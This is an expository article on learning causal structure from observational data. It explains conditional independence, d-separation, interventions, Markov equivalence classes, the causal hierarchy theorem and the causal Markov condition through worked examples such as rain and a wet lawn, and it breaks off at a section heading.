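# Learning causal structure from statistical data: what the methods of Pearl and of Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines can and cannot establish

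## What does a causal graph say that a probability distribution does not?

Causal discovery is the part of statistics that tries to infer which variables cause which from recorded data, without an experiment. Its modern form dates from around 1990, when Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma at the University of California, Los Angeles, and separately Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines at Carnegie Mellon University, showed that patterns of correlation can sometimes reveal the direction of causes, even though correlation is not causation. Researchers have a strong incentive to try this because many experiments are too expensive or unethical to run. Spirtes also pointed out in *Introduction to Causal Inference* (2010) that in fields such as genetics, a data set can cover tens of thousands of variables, far more than anyone could test one by one.

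A causal graph describes what would change if somebody intervened, whereas a probability distribution describes which values tend to occur together. Most of the argument about causal discovery concerns how much of the graph can be inferred from the distribution.

### What a distribution contains

A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of values of a set of variables. Suppose the variables are whether it rained overnight and whether the lawn is wet in the morning. It rains on 30% of nights, and the lawn is wet on 90% of mornings after rain and on 10% of mornings after a dry night, perhaps from dew. The joint distribution consists of four numbers: 0.27 for rain and a wet lawn, 0.03 for rain and a dry lawn, 0.07 for no rain and a wet lawn, and 0.63 for no rain and a dry lawn. Someone who observed the rain and the lawn for a thousand years without intervening would learn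 these four numbers very precisely, but nothing else about how rain and a wet lawn go together on a given night.

Two variables are independent if the value of one carries no information about the other, which means that the probability of each combination of values is the product of their separate probabilities. Rain and the wetness of the lawn are not independent. It rains on 30% of mornings and the lawn is wet on 34%, so under independence rain and a wet lawn would occur together on 0.3 × 0.34, or about 10%, of mornings, but they occur together on 27%.

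X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, X carries no further information about Y. In symbols, P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z) for every value of Z that can occur. Taller children tend to read better than shorter ones, mostly because they are older. Among children of exactly the same age, height presumably carries little or no information about reading. If it carries none, height and reading are independent given age.

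For variables measured on a scale, statisticians often use partial correlation instead: the correlation left between X and Y after removing the linear influence of Z from both. Writing r(X,Y) for the ordinary correlation, the formula for three variables is

r(X,Y | Z) = ( r(X,Y) − r(X,Z) × r(Y,Z) ) / √( (1 − r(X,Z)²) × (1 − r(Y,Z)²) )

If height correlates with age at 0.8, reading with age at 0.5, and height with reading at 0.4, the numerator of the partial correlation of height and reading given age is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0. Age therefore accounts for the whole correlation between height and reading.

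Partial correlation is popular largely because it is easy to compute, but it is only a substitute for conditional independence. When the variables follow a joint normal distribution, a partial correlation is zero if and only if the corresponding conditional independence holds, as Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008) note in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*. Outside the normal case, neither implies the other, as Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) prove by counterexample in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*. For example, the sum of two dice and the difference between them have zero correlation, but they are not independent, because a sum of twelve forces the difference to be zero.

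### What a causal graph adds

A causal graph is a directed acyclic graph (DAG) with one node per variable and arrows that run from direct causes to their effects and never form a loop. The parents of X are the variables with an arrow into X, and its descendants are the variables reachable from X by following arrows forwards.

Spirtes defines "direct cause" by an experiment, which may be imaginary. An experimenter fixes every variable in the set except B, then changes A alone. If this changes the probabilities of B for some choice of values, A is a direct cause of B. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables are in the set. Smoking may be a direct cause of lung cancer in a graph with no variable for damage to the lining of the airways, but stop being one when that variable is added. Scheines, in *An Introduction to Causal Inference*, allows a causal graph to leave out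 such intermediate steps, as well as other causes of cancer such as asbestos. But the graph must include any common cause of two variables already in it.

The link between the graph and the distribution is a factorisation. Probability theory lets anyone write any joint distribution of three variables as P(X) × P(Z | X) × P(Y | X, Z). The graph X → Z → Y makes a stronger claim, because X is not a parent of Y: the last factor shortens to P(Y | Z). In general, a distribution factorises according to a graph if it equals the product, over all the variables, of the probability of each variable given its parents:

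P(V₁, …, Vₙ) = P(V₁ | parents of V₁) × … × P(Vₙ | parents of Vₙ)

An unrestricted distribution over three yes-or-no variables takes seven numbers to specify, while one that factorises according to X → Z → Y takes five. A graph's content therefore lies in its missing arrows. As Pearl explains in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009), an arrow only allows for an influence, which may be weak or zero, whereas a missing arrow means there is none. The rest of this section relies on the causal Markov condition, the substantive assumption that real systems produce distributions that factorise according to their causal graphs.

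### Chains, forks and colliders

Three variables in a row can form three basic patterns.

In a chain, X → Z → Y, X affects Y through Z. For example, rain wets the pavement, and the wet pavement makes John slip. Rain and slipping are correlated, but if we already know whether the pavement is wet, knowing whether it rained does not help us predict whether John will slip.

In a fork, X ← Z → Y, Z is a common cause of X and Y. Scheines's example is smoking, which yellows the fingers and causes lung cancer. Yellow fingers predict cancer across the whole population, but not among people who smoke equally.

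In a collider, X → Z ← Y, by contrast, X and Y are independent, but learning Z can make them dependent. Rain and a broken pipe both wet the pavement but are unrelated. Once someone sees that the pavement is wet, finding the broken pipe makes rain less likely, because the pipe already explains the water. Geiger and Pearl (2013), in *On the Logic of Causal Models*, the source of both pavement examples, call this explaining away. In a simpler example from Pearl, two fair coins are tossed and a truthful witness reports that at least one landed tails. If the second coin is heads, the first must be tails; if the second is tails, the first is tails with probability one half. The report makes the coins dependent without any physical interaction between them.

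Partial correlations show the contrast in numbers. Suppose all the variables are normal, the influences are linear, and each arrow carries a correlation of 0.6. In the chain and in the fork, the outer variables correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, the formula subtracts exactly 0.36, and the partial correlation is zero. In the collider the outer variables start with a correlation of zero, the formula still subtracts 0.36, and the result is −0.36/0.64, or about −0.56. Controlling for the middle variable removes a correlation in two of the patterns and manufactures one in the collider. (One practical moral is that controlling for more variables is not always safer.)

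Causal discovery depends heavily on this asymmetry. No chain or fork can produce the collider's pattern of independence, as Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026) explain in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*. Finding that pattern in data is therefore evidence about which way the arrows point.

### Reading independences off a larger graph

Larger graphs combine the three patterns, and the rule that handles the combinations is d-separation (the d stands for "directional"). A path between two variables is any run of arrows that connects them, whichever way the arrows point. A collider on a path is a variable into which two arrows of that path point. A set S of variables blocks a path if either of these holds:

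- some variable on the path is in S and is not a collider on that path;
- some collider on the path is outside S, and so are all its descendants.

If S blocks every path between X and Y, then S d-separates X from Y, and X and Y are independent given S in every distribution that factorises according to the graph. The definition of blocking includes a collider's descendants because they provide evidence about the collider. For example, learning that someone slipped is indirect evidence that the pavement was wet.

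Geiger and Pearl apply the rule to a graph of five numbered variables, which is easier to follow with names attached. Let the season influence both rain and the use of a sprinkler, let rain and the sprinkler each wet the pavement, and let a wet pavement cause falls:

season → rain, season → sprinkler, rain → pavement, sprinkler → pavement, pavement → fall

Rain and the sprinkler are independent given the season, because a set S containing only the season blocks both paths between them. The path rain ← season → sprinkler runs through the season, which is in S and is not a collider. The path rain → pavement ← sprinkler has a collider at the pavement, and neither the pavement nor its descendant, someone's fall, is in S. Adding the fall to S opens the path through the pavement, so the rule no longer implies independence. This is correct, because on a July day when someone has slipped, learning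 that the sprinkler was off should raise one's estimate of the chance that it rained.

Two theorems from 1988 justify the rule (the online versions of both papers are dated 2013). Verma and Pearl (2013) proved in *Causal Networks* that every independence the rule certifies follows from the graph. Geiger and Pearl proved that the rule finds every independence that follows from the graph, by constructing, for any independence it does not certify, a distribution that fits the graph but violates that independence. An open path allows a dependence but does not guarantee one, because the numbers in a particular distribution can happen to cancel.

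These independences are also the main way to check a causal graph against ordinary data. A researcher can list the partial correlations that should be zero if the graph is right, then test whether they are. *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, uses the rule to identify, before any data come in, the one coefficient in a regression that must be zero.

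### Seeing and setting

So far the arrows have only encoded independences compactly, and someone could use them this way without believing anything about causes. Scheines explicitly distinguishes using a graph to represent a set of distributions from using it to represent a causal structure. The causal use begins when someone asks what would happen under an intervention.

Spirtes illustrates the difference with red wine. Suppose that moderate drinkers have fewer heart attacks, but only because people of a certain social position both drink moderately and live healthily in other ways. An insurance company can charge moderate drinkers lower premiums without knowing why they have fewer heart attacks. An epidemiologist who is thinking of encouraging everybody to drink a glass a day needs to know why, since the new drinkers will not have the social position that protected the old ones. The insurer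 needs the probability of a heart attack given that a person is observed to drink, while the epidemiologist needs the probability given that somebody sets the person's drinking. Pearl writes the second quantity with a special operator, as P(heart attack | do(wine)), because ordinary probability notation cannot express it.

Causal graphs give this quantity a definite meaning. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, which removes the arrows into that variable and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. In the factorisation, one deletes the factor for that variable and keeps the others. The intervention must directly change only that variable. Scheines imagines a researcher who studies whether athletic performance affects confidence, and who lowers performance with a drug that also makes people anxious. Because the drug changes both variables directly, the result reveals little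 about how performance affects confidence.

The wet lawn example comes from *Causal Inference*, a set of lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon's statistics department, which contain no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Seeing a wet lawn is good evidence of rain. The lawn is wet on 34% of mornings, and on 27% of mornings it is wet after rain, so P(rain | wet) = 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79, up from P(rain) = 0.3. Now suppose that someone soaks the lawn with a hose every evening regardless of the weather. In the graph Rain → Wet, this cuts the arrow into Wet and deletes the factor P(wet | rain), leaving only P(rain). P(rain | do(wet)) is 0.3 because hosing the lawn does not cause rain.

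The reversed graph, Wet → Rain, factorises the distribution as P(wet) × P(rain | wet), with P(wet) = 0.34, P(rain | wet) = 0.79 and P(rain | dry) = 0.045. The table shows the products for both graphs, calculated from rounded factors.

| Night and morning | Rain → Wet | Wet → Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Rain, wet lawn | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.34 × 0.79 = 0.27 |
| Rain, dry lawn | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.66 × 0.045 = 0.03 |
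| No rain, wet lawn | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.34 × 0.21 = 0.07 |
| No rain, dry lawn | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.66 × 0.955 = 0.63 |

The two graphs fit the data equally well, and would do so whatever the four numbers in the table were. But in the reversed graph no arrow runs into Wet, so intervening on the lawn removes no arrows, and the predicted probability of rain after hosing is P(rain | wet) = 0.79. We know this is wrong from experience with rain and lawns, not from the table. The predictions also differ if someone could make it rain: Rain → Wet predicts a wet lawn 90% of the time, while the reversed graph predicts the usual 34%.

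A causal graph implies predictions about interventions, and in the two-variable case the joint distribution cannot show which graph's predictions are right. More data would only give more exact estimates of the four numbers, whereas an experiment with a hose over a few evenings would settle the question. Pearl generalizes from cases like this that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" which observation alone cannot test. He applies this principle to causal discovery too, where he identifies the assumption as faithfulness, which he also calls stability. Roughly, it says that the independences in the data come from the structure of the graph and not from a numerical coincidence.

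### Structural equations

Structural equations are a second notation for the same ideas, and often a more convenient one. Each equation gives a variable as a function of its parents and a noise term, which stands for everything else that influences the variable. The geneticist Sewall Wright was using linear versions in the 1920s. For a disease X and a symptom Y, he would write Y = βX + U. This can be rearranged as X = (Y − U)/β, which looks as though the symptom causes the disease, so Wright drew arrows beside his equations to rule out that reading. A structural equation is more like an assignment in a computer program, which computes a result from the values on the right and assigns it to the variable on the left.

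The lawn example can be written as a two-line program. The first line makes it rain if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below 0.3. The second line makes the lawn wet if it rained and dry if it didn't, except that one time in ten, at random, it does the opposite. Run over many nights, this program produces exactly the four probabilities above. Intervening on the lawn means replacing the second line with one that sets the lawn to wet. The first line does not mention the lawn, so the probability of rain stays at 0.3.

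If the noise terms are independent of one another and the graph has no loops, the distribution factorises according to the graph, whatever functions the equations use. If the equations are linear, β is the average change in Y when an intervention raises X by one unit.

### Two tasks that are easy to confuse

Researchers use "causal inference" to mean either estimating the size of a causal effect when the graph is given or finding the graph.

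The first job can be hard in practice, but its logic is well understood. In the wine example, suppose that half the population is well off, and that the five-year risk of a heart attack is 2% for the well off and 6% for everybody else, whether or not they drink. If 80% of the well off and 20% of the others drink moderately, then 80% of the drinkers are well off, and their average risk is 2.8%, against 5.2% for the non-drinkers. Given the graph wine ← status → heart attack, we find the effect of setting everyone's drinking by averaging the risks over the whole population's mix of status, half and half, instead of the drinkers' mix. The risk is then 4% whether people drink or not, so the campaign would be useless.

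This calculation needs the graph and cannot correct a wrong one. Suppose an analyst believed the chain wine → status → heart attack, in which drinking wine makes people rich. This graph fits the same joint distribution perfectly, and it implies that the campaign would lower the risk to 2.8%, because the new drinkers would become as rich as the existing ones.

Pearl and Verma, and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, took on the second job, which is to start from data about wine, status and heart attacks without knowing the arrows and work out as many of them as possible. Spirtes aims for a set of causal models, as small as possible, that contains a true one, because singling out the true model is generally not feasible. He also concedes that a causal model's predictions can be harder to check than a forecast of tomorrow's rain, because they concern a population that someone has intervened on, and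 that population may never exist. The Carnegie Mellon lecture notes are much harsher, and describe finding the graph from data as "statistically impossible despite the large number of papers on the topic".

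## Why can different causal graphs produce the same data?

Measuring more variables than just rain and a wet lawn helps show which graph is right, but only in combination with assumptions about how causes produce data. Without such assumptions, many graphs fit any given distribution perfectly, and they imply different effects of interventions. To set sampling error aside, suppose from here on that a researcher knows the joint distribution exactly.

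### A complete graph fits any distribution

The chain rule of probability writes the joint distribution of any set of variables as a product with one factor per variable. The variables can be taken in any order, and each factor is a variable's probability given all the earlier ones. Each such product is also the factorisation of a graph in which every variable has all the earlier ones as its parents. Statisticians call this graph complete. It has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it fits every distribution over them. Each order gives a different complete graph, so six complete graphs fit any distribution of three variables, and 3,628,800 fit any distribution of ten.

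In the wine example, all six complete graphs over status, wine and heart attacks reproduce the same eight probabilities. Time order rules out the four in which a heart attack comes before at least one of the other two variables. The remaining two give different predictions about whether the campaign to get everybody drinking would work.

Drinkers and non-drinkers of the same status run the same risk, so both graphs fit the data just as well without the arrow from wine to heart attacks. Preferring the simpler graphs is sensible, but it is an extra assumption, and it isn't enough to identify the right graph here. Removing the arrow leaves the earlier fork and chain, which imply different results for the campaign.

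### A hidden cause with four states

If unmeasured variables are allowed, even more graphs can produce the same data. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, show how to reproduce any joint distribution of two yes-or-no variables X and Y using a graph with no arrow between them. They introduce a hidden cause Z with four states, one for each combination of values of X and Y, and give each state the probability of its combination. Z determines both variables. In its first state X and Y are both 0, in its second X is 0 and Y is 1, and so on. Given Z, X and Y are constant and therefore independent, so the distribution factorises according to X ← Z → Y.

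In the lawn example, Z would be the kind of night. On 27% of nights, Z brings both rain and a wet lawn, on 3% it brings rain but leaves the lawn dry, and so on for the other two combinations. In this story rain never wets the lawn, which is absurd only because we already know that rain wets things. The table compares what the three graphs imply about interventions, given the same four probabilities.

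| Graph | Chance of a wet lawn if somebody makes it rain | Chance of rain if somebody wets the lawn |
|---|---|---|
| Rain → Wet | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Wet → Rain | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| Rain ← Z → Wet | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Z needs only two states to reproduce these data. It could be a weather front that arrives on 30% of nights, always brings rain, and, separately from the rain, leaves the lawn wet nine times in ten. Without the front, the lawn is wet on one morning in ten. This version looks much less contrived than the four-state one and gives the same four probabilities. The four-state version, however, extends to any number of variables, because a hidden cause with one state for every combination of values can reproduce any distribution over them. For ten yes-or-no variables, that takes 1,024 states.

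Two variables can also share a hidden cause when an arrow connects them, and then their correlation doesn't determine even the sign of the effect. In another example from Robins and colleagues, X is the number of cigarettes a person smokes in a year, Y is a measure of disease at a later time, and Z stands for all their common causes. The equations are X = aZ + noise and Y = bX + cZ + noise, and each variable has a variance of 1, so the correlation between smoking and disease is b + ac. If the correlation is 0.2, smoking may account for all of it (b = 0.2, c = 0) or none of it (b = 0, a = 0.5, c = 0.4). Smoking may even protect people (b = −0.3) if a and c are both about 0.71, because the common causes then raise the correlation by more than the protection lowers it. Knowing that the smoking came before the disease doesn't rule out any of these possibilities. Examples like this explain why,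 as Robins and colleagues put it, common statistical wisdom holds that observational studies cannot reveal causal effects unless researchers measure every possible common cause.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) generalized examples of this kind into the causal hierarchy theorem in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. Following Pearl, they sort questions about a system into three layers. The first is about seeing (how many of the patients who took a drug recovered?), the second is about doing (how many would recover if somebody gave the drug to everyone?), and the third is about imagining (would this patient, who took the drug and died, have lived without it?). A full set of structural equations, together with the probabilities of the noise terms, determines the answers in all three layers. The theorem allows the noise terms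 to depend on one another, so it covers systems with hidden common causes.

A higher layer collapses into a lower one if the lower layer's answers determine the higher layer's, meaning that every model that agrees with the true one on every lower-layer question also agrees with it on every higher-layer question. The theorem is that this almost never happens.

"Almost never" here means that if the true model were drawn at random from any smooth probability distribution over models, meaning one that doesn't put extra probability on special cases, the chance of drawing a model in which some layer collapses would be exactly zero. Exceptions exist, because events with zero probability can still occur (a dart that lands on a board always hits some point, though each point had zero probability of being hit), but they need special numerical values.

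The "almost" is unnecessary for anyone trying to learn causes from data, because the second layer never collapses into the first, whatever the true model is. Bareinboim and colleagues prove this, as do Ibeling and Icard (2021) in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*. The exceptions all concern the step from the second layer, doing, to the third, imagining. For example, if X is a coin flip and Y always copies it, experiments are enough to work out what Y would have been had the coin landed the other way, because X fully determines Y.

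The proof that seeing never determines doing has two cases. If some of the variables depend on one another, a single hidden cause gives a rival model that fits the same distribution and in which no measured variable affects any other. (If the truth is already like that, a complete graph can serve as the rival.) If the variables are all independent, the rival needs an effect that leaves no trace in the distribution. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a treatment and recovery, in which half the patients take the treatment, half of those who take it recover, and half of those who don't take it recover as well. The obvious conclusion is that the treatment does nothing. But suppose there are four equally large groups of patients:

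- the first takes the treatment and would have recovered anyway;
- the second takes it and does not recover;
- the third declines it and recovers;
- the fourth declines it and does not recover, but would have recovered with it.

The data are identical, yet giving everybody the treatment would raise the recovery rate from one half to three quarters, because the treatment would help only patients who never take it.

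This example depends on the group sizes balancing perfectly, and most people would bet against such a coincidence. But that bet is an assumption about causes, not part of the joint distribution. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright summarizes the general point as "no causes in, no causes out". The theorem's force comes from comparing the truth with every possible model, including ones with arbitrary hidden causes and exact cancellations. Bareinboim and colleagues say that the theorem is not a general impossibility result, and that under arguably mild assumptions researchers can often recover parts of the graph.

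The theorem does rule out the idea that sufficiently good prediction brings causal knowledge with it. In another of their examples, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to some disease. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it and kills every other patient who takes it. Nearly all resistant patients have high blood pressure, none of the others do, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure. As a result, 74% of the patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. A forecaster who learned these numbers from hospital records would predict survival rates accurately for as long as doctors kept prescribing in the same way. But an official who concluded from them that everyone should take the drug would cause many deaths, because 25% of the population would survive if everybody took it, compared with 40% if nobody did.

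More flexible models don't solve this problem. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) shows that for almost any true system, there is a model with neural networks as its structural equations that matches the observed distribution perfectly but behaves differently under intervention.

### What conditional independences rule out

The rival models so far have relied on superfluous arrows, hidden causes or exact coincidences, all of which the founders of causal discovery excluded by assumption. If every common cause is measured, the graph has no loops, and the conditional independences in the distribution are exactly those that the graph implies by d-separation, a researcher can reject any graph that implies a different set of independences. More than one graph may still remain.

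Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, studied when two graphs are equivalent, meaning that each can produce every distribution the other can. The chain X → Y → Z factorises as P(X) × P(Y | X) × P(Z | Y). Since P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y), this equals P(Y) × P(X | Y) × P(Z | Y), which is the factorisation of the fork X ← Y → Z. The same step applied to Y and Z turns the fork into the reversed chain X ← Y ← Z. So the three graphs are equivalent, and all of them imply that X and Z are independent given Y. The collider X → Y ← Z is not equivalent to them because it implies that X and Z are independent when Y is *not* given.

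By their theorem, two causal graphs of any size are equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same unshielded colliders. The skeleton is the graph without the directions of its arrows. A collider X → Z ← Y is unshielded if there is no arrow between X and Y.

An arrow between two variables is a path with nothing in the middle, so no set of other variables can block it. If there is no arrow between them, the set of all their parents d-separates them. Two variables are therefore joined in the skeleton exactly when no set of other variables makes them independent, so equivalent graphs must have the same skeleton.

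Suppose that X and Y are both joined to Z but not to each other. Then X and Y must be independent conditional on some set of variables S. If Z is not a collider between them, S has to contain Z, since nothing else blocks the path through Z. If Z is a collider, S cannot contain Z, because including it would open the path. So to tell whether Z is a collider, it is enough to find one such set and check whether Z is in it. This works only for unshielded colliders, because if X and Y were joined, no set would make them independent.

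These two features are also sufficient. If two graphs share them, every open path in one has a matching open path in the other. *An Algorithm for Deciding if a Set of Observed Independencies* (2013) proves this by induction on the number of colliders along the path.

A graph's Markov equivalence class is the set of all graphs equivalent to it. In the graph of the season, the rain, the sprinkler, the pavement and the fall, the only unshielded collider is rain → pavement ← sprinkler, so those two arrows point the same way in every member of the class. The arrow from the pavement to the fall isn't part of any collider, but it is also fixed, because reversing it would create a new unshielded collider, rain → pavement ← fall. The links between the season and its two effects can form a fork (as in the true graph) or a chain in either direction, but not a collider, so the class has three members.

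A class is usually drawn as a CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph), which has arrows where all the members agree on the direction and plain lines where they differ. Verma and Pearl called it the completed pattern. The CPDAG here has three arrows and two plain lines. Without any experiment, a researcher who accepts the assumptions can conclude that wet pavements cause falls and not the reverse. The researcher cannot tell from the independences whether the season affects the rain or the rain affects the season.

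### One set of correlations, three graphs

Background knowledge helps less with exercise, mood and sleep than with the weather and the seasons. Suppose that exercise and mood correlate at 0.8, mood and sleep at 0.5, and exercise and sleep at 0.4 (the numbers are invented). As with height, age and reading, the partial correlation of exercise and sleep given mood is zero, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The correlation of 0.4 rules out a collider at mood, which would make exercise and sleep uncorrelated. The two chains (exercise → mood → sleep and its reverse) and the fork (exercise ← mood → sleep) remain possible.

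In this example, exercise, mood and sleep are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the influences are linear. In the chain exercise → mood → sleep, the equations are mood = 0.8 × exercise + noise and sleep = 0.5 × mood + noise. In the fork exercise ← mood → sleep, they are exercise = 0.8 × mood + noise and sleep = 0.5 × mood + noise. In the reversed chain exercise ← mood ← sleep, they are mood = 0.5 × sleep + noise and exercise = 0.8 × mood + noise. With suitable amounts of noise, all three graphs give a correlation of 0.8 between exercise and mood, 0.5 between mood and sleep, and 0.4 between exercise and sleep. These correlations determine the whole joint normal distribution, so the three graphs fit equally well at every sample size, and no statistical test or score based on fit can distinguish them.

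They do differ about interventions. The table shows the average effect of raising one variable by one unit from outside.

| Graph | Raise mood: change in exercise | Raise mood: change in sleep | Raise exercise: change in sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise → mood → sleep | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Exercise ← mood ← sleep | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Exercise ← mood → sleep | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

A doctor who tries to improve patients' sleep by improving their mood will succeed if the first or third graph is true and fail if the second is. Nothing in the data makes the three graphs equally likely, so we can't conclude that the chance of success is two in three. The class does narrow the effect of mood on sleep to either 0.5 or zero, whereas in the smoking example, with a possible hidden cause, the effect could be positive, negative or absent. To choose between the two values, the doctor needs an experiment, background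 knowledge, or stronger assumptions about the equations.

### How large are the classes?

Equivalence is more than a minor nuisance because classes often have more than two members. The largest class on n variables consists of the n! complete graphs, one for each ordering of the variables. A chain of n variables without colliders belongs to a class of n graphs, because any variable can be the starting point, with all the arrows pointing away from it.

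For a long time, the evidence suggested that these cases were unusual. *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (Gillispie and Perlman, 2013) describes a program that counted every class on up to ten variables. For ten variables, it found roughly 1.1 × 10¹⁸ classes, with an average of only 3.73 graphs each. About 27.5% of the classes contained a single graph, so in those classes the independences settle the direction of every arrow.

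*On the Number and Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Schmid and Sly, 2022) proves that if a graph on n variables is chosen uniformly at random, the expected size of its Markov equivalence class stays below a fixed bound however large n is. The average number of graphs per class also approaches a constant as n grows, estimated from simulations at about 3.94.

The average size of a class differs from the average size of the class that a randomly chosen graph belongs to. With three variables, there are 25 graphs in 11 classes, so the average class has 2.3 members. But a randomly chosen graph belongs, on average, to a class of 3.2, because the big classes contain more of the graphs. "Fewer than four" is true of the first average. The second matters to a researcher whose true graph is a random draw. Schmid and Sly prove that it is bounded, without giving a figure.

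A more serious problem is that "uniformly at random" poorly describes the systems scientists study. Most possible graphs on n variables are dense, because there are far more ways to arrange many arrows than few. Among Gillispie and Perlman's ten-variable classes, the median has 25 arrows out of a possible 45. Their formula for the median implies about 2,500 arrows for a hundred variables, so a typical variable would be directly linked to about fifty others. Most researchers expect real systems to be much sparser, and many discovery methods work best if they are.

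The size of the class depends heavily on the graph's density. *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* (Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman, 2025) uses the fact that reversing an arrow V → W gives an equivalent graph exactly when V and W have the same parents, leaving aside V itself. In a dense random graph, two variables rarely have the same parents, so few arrows are reversible. In a sparse graph, many variables have only one parent, which itself has none, and the arrow between them is reversible. If two reversible arrows have no variable in common, reversing one doesn't affect the other. A graph with k such separate arrows therefore belongs to a class with at least 2ᵏ members, which is more than a million when k is 20.

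Jahn and colleagues prove that random sparse graphs contain many such arrows. If the average number of links per variable stays constant as the number of variables n grows, the class has at least 2 to the power of a constant times n/(log n)² members, which is nearly exponential in n. The mechanism behind this result doesn't depend on the size of the graph, but the bound is useful only for very large graphs, because the constant in the proof is so small that it guarantees next to nothing for a thousand variables. Jahn and colleagues call for numerical studies of smaller graphs.

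Researchers can know the direction of most links even when the equivalence class is huge. *Reversible MCMC on Markov Equivalence Classes of Sparse Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012) reports experiments on sparse graphs with up to thousands of variables. In most classes, most links had a settled direction. The undirected pieces were mostly small, and their number grew roughly in proportion to the number of variables. This is consistent with the exponential bound because the size of the class is the product of the number of ways to orient each piece. If 20 of a graph's 200 links are separately reversible, its class has about a million members, yet the independences settle 90% of its arrows. The size of the class matters more when someone needs the one true graph, or when a method must output a single graph and guess the undecided arrows, which also affects its benchmark scores. For most other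 purposes, knowing which arrows are undecided is more useful.

All of this assumes that there are no loops and no hidden common causes. Jahn and colleagues show that if either assumption is dropped, classes are large even under the uniform average. Any loop can be reversed without changing the independences the graph implies, provided that each arrow entering it from outside is moved back by one variable. If the variables of a random graph that allows loops are split into separate groups of three, about a quarter of the groups contain a loop. Each of these loops can be reversed independently of the others, so the expected size of the class grows exponentially with n.

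Hidden common causes make the problem worse. The expected class size is then at least 2 to the power of a constant times n², and graphs in the same class need not even share a skeleton. Suppose that a lottery decides who gets a place on a training course, the course affects wages, and unmeasured motivation affects both attendance and wages. The lottery and wages are dependent, because the lottery affects attendance and attendance affects wages. Controlling for attendance doesn't remove the dependence, because attendance is a collider between the lottery and motivation. So no set of measured variables makes the lottery and wages independent. The same would be true if the lottery affected wages directly, for instance by discouraging the losers, so conditional independences alone cannot show whether that arrow exists.

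## What does the causal Markov condition assume, and when does it fail?

Conditional independences can rule out a causal graph only if the graph has predictable consequences for the data. The causal Markov condition provides these by assuming that, given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything that is not its effect. In the graph of the season, the rain, the sprinkler, the pavement and the fall, the only direct cause of the fall is the wet pavement. Once we know whether the pavement is wet, also knowing the season, the rain and the sprinkler should not help us predict whether somebody falls. In graphs without loops, the condition is equivalent to both the factorisation and the d-separation rule, so a counterexample to one is a counterexample to all three.

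### Reichenbach's principle

The idea is older than causal graphs. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the principle of the common cause in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. According to this principle, if two events are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause, and in the latter case they are independent given that cause.

Reichenbach's example is a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers. The food is tainted on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 on those nights and 0.1 on the others, so each is ill on 17% of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights (0.17²), but both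 are ill on 7.3%. The correlation disappears if we look only at nights with tainted food, or only at nights with good food. The principle applies to kinds of events, not single occasions. When both actors are ill on a given night, the chance that the food was tainted is about 88%, so it could still be bad luck.

The principle follows from the causal Markov condition. If X and Y are dependent, some path between them has no collider, since otherwise the empty set would d-separate them. Going from X to Y, this path can't follow an arrow forwards and later follow one backwards, because the variable where it turned would be a collider. So there are three possibilities. All the arrows point forwards, and X causes Y; all of them point backwards, and Y causes X; or the path goes backwards to some variable and then forwards to Y, and that variable is a common cause. Inferring a correlation from a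 causal connection also requires faithfulness.

### What the derivation takes for granted

Pearl and Verma gave the usual justification of the condition in 1991. It assumes structural equations without loops and with independent noise terms, so every variable is a function of its own noise and the noise of its ancestors. The noise term of any variable X affects only X and its effects. All the other variables, including the parents of X, are functions of other noise terms, so X's noise is independent of all of them together. Once we know the parents' values, X varies only with its own noise. The variables that X does not affect carry no information about that noise, so they add no information about X, as the condition states.

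The proof works for any functions, so its substantive assumption is that the noise terms are independent. The natural reason to believe this is that the noise terms have no causal connection with one another and causally unconnected things are not correlated, which is Reichenbach's principle applied to the noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore denies that the condition can justify the principle, since both rest on comparable assumptions. Kugler and colleagues agree that the condition holds by construction once someone accepts a model of this kind, and add that accepting the model is a substantive commitment. The derivation does give researchers a more concrete question to ask, namely whether anything outside the graph influences two of the variables in it.

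Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, tries to explain the independence by making it part of what causation is. On his account, X causes Y if X is an ancestor of Y in a system of deterministic laws with independent noise terms. In his main example, weight and anxiety each raise blood pressure. The equation for blood pressure can be rearranged into equations that make weight and anxiety depend on blood pressure instead. These allow the same values, but their noise terms are no longer independent, and for Papineau this is why they get the causal order wrong. He admits that some contrived systems with independent noise do not match the real causes, and he adds requirements to exclude them. If the account is right, it explains why the condition holds where it does, but a researcher cannot use it to determine whether the variables in a particular data set belong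 to such a system.

### Why the common causes must be in the graph

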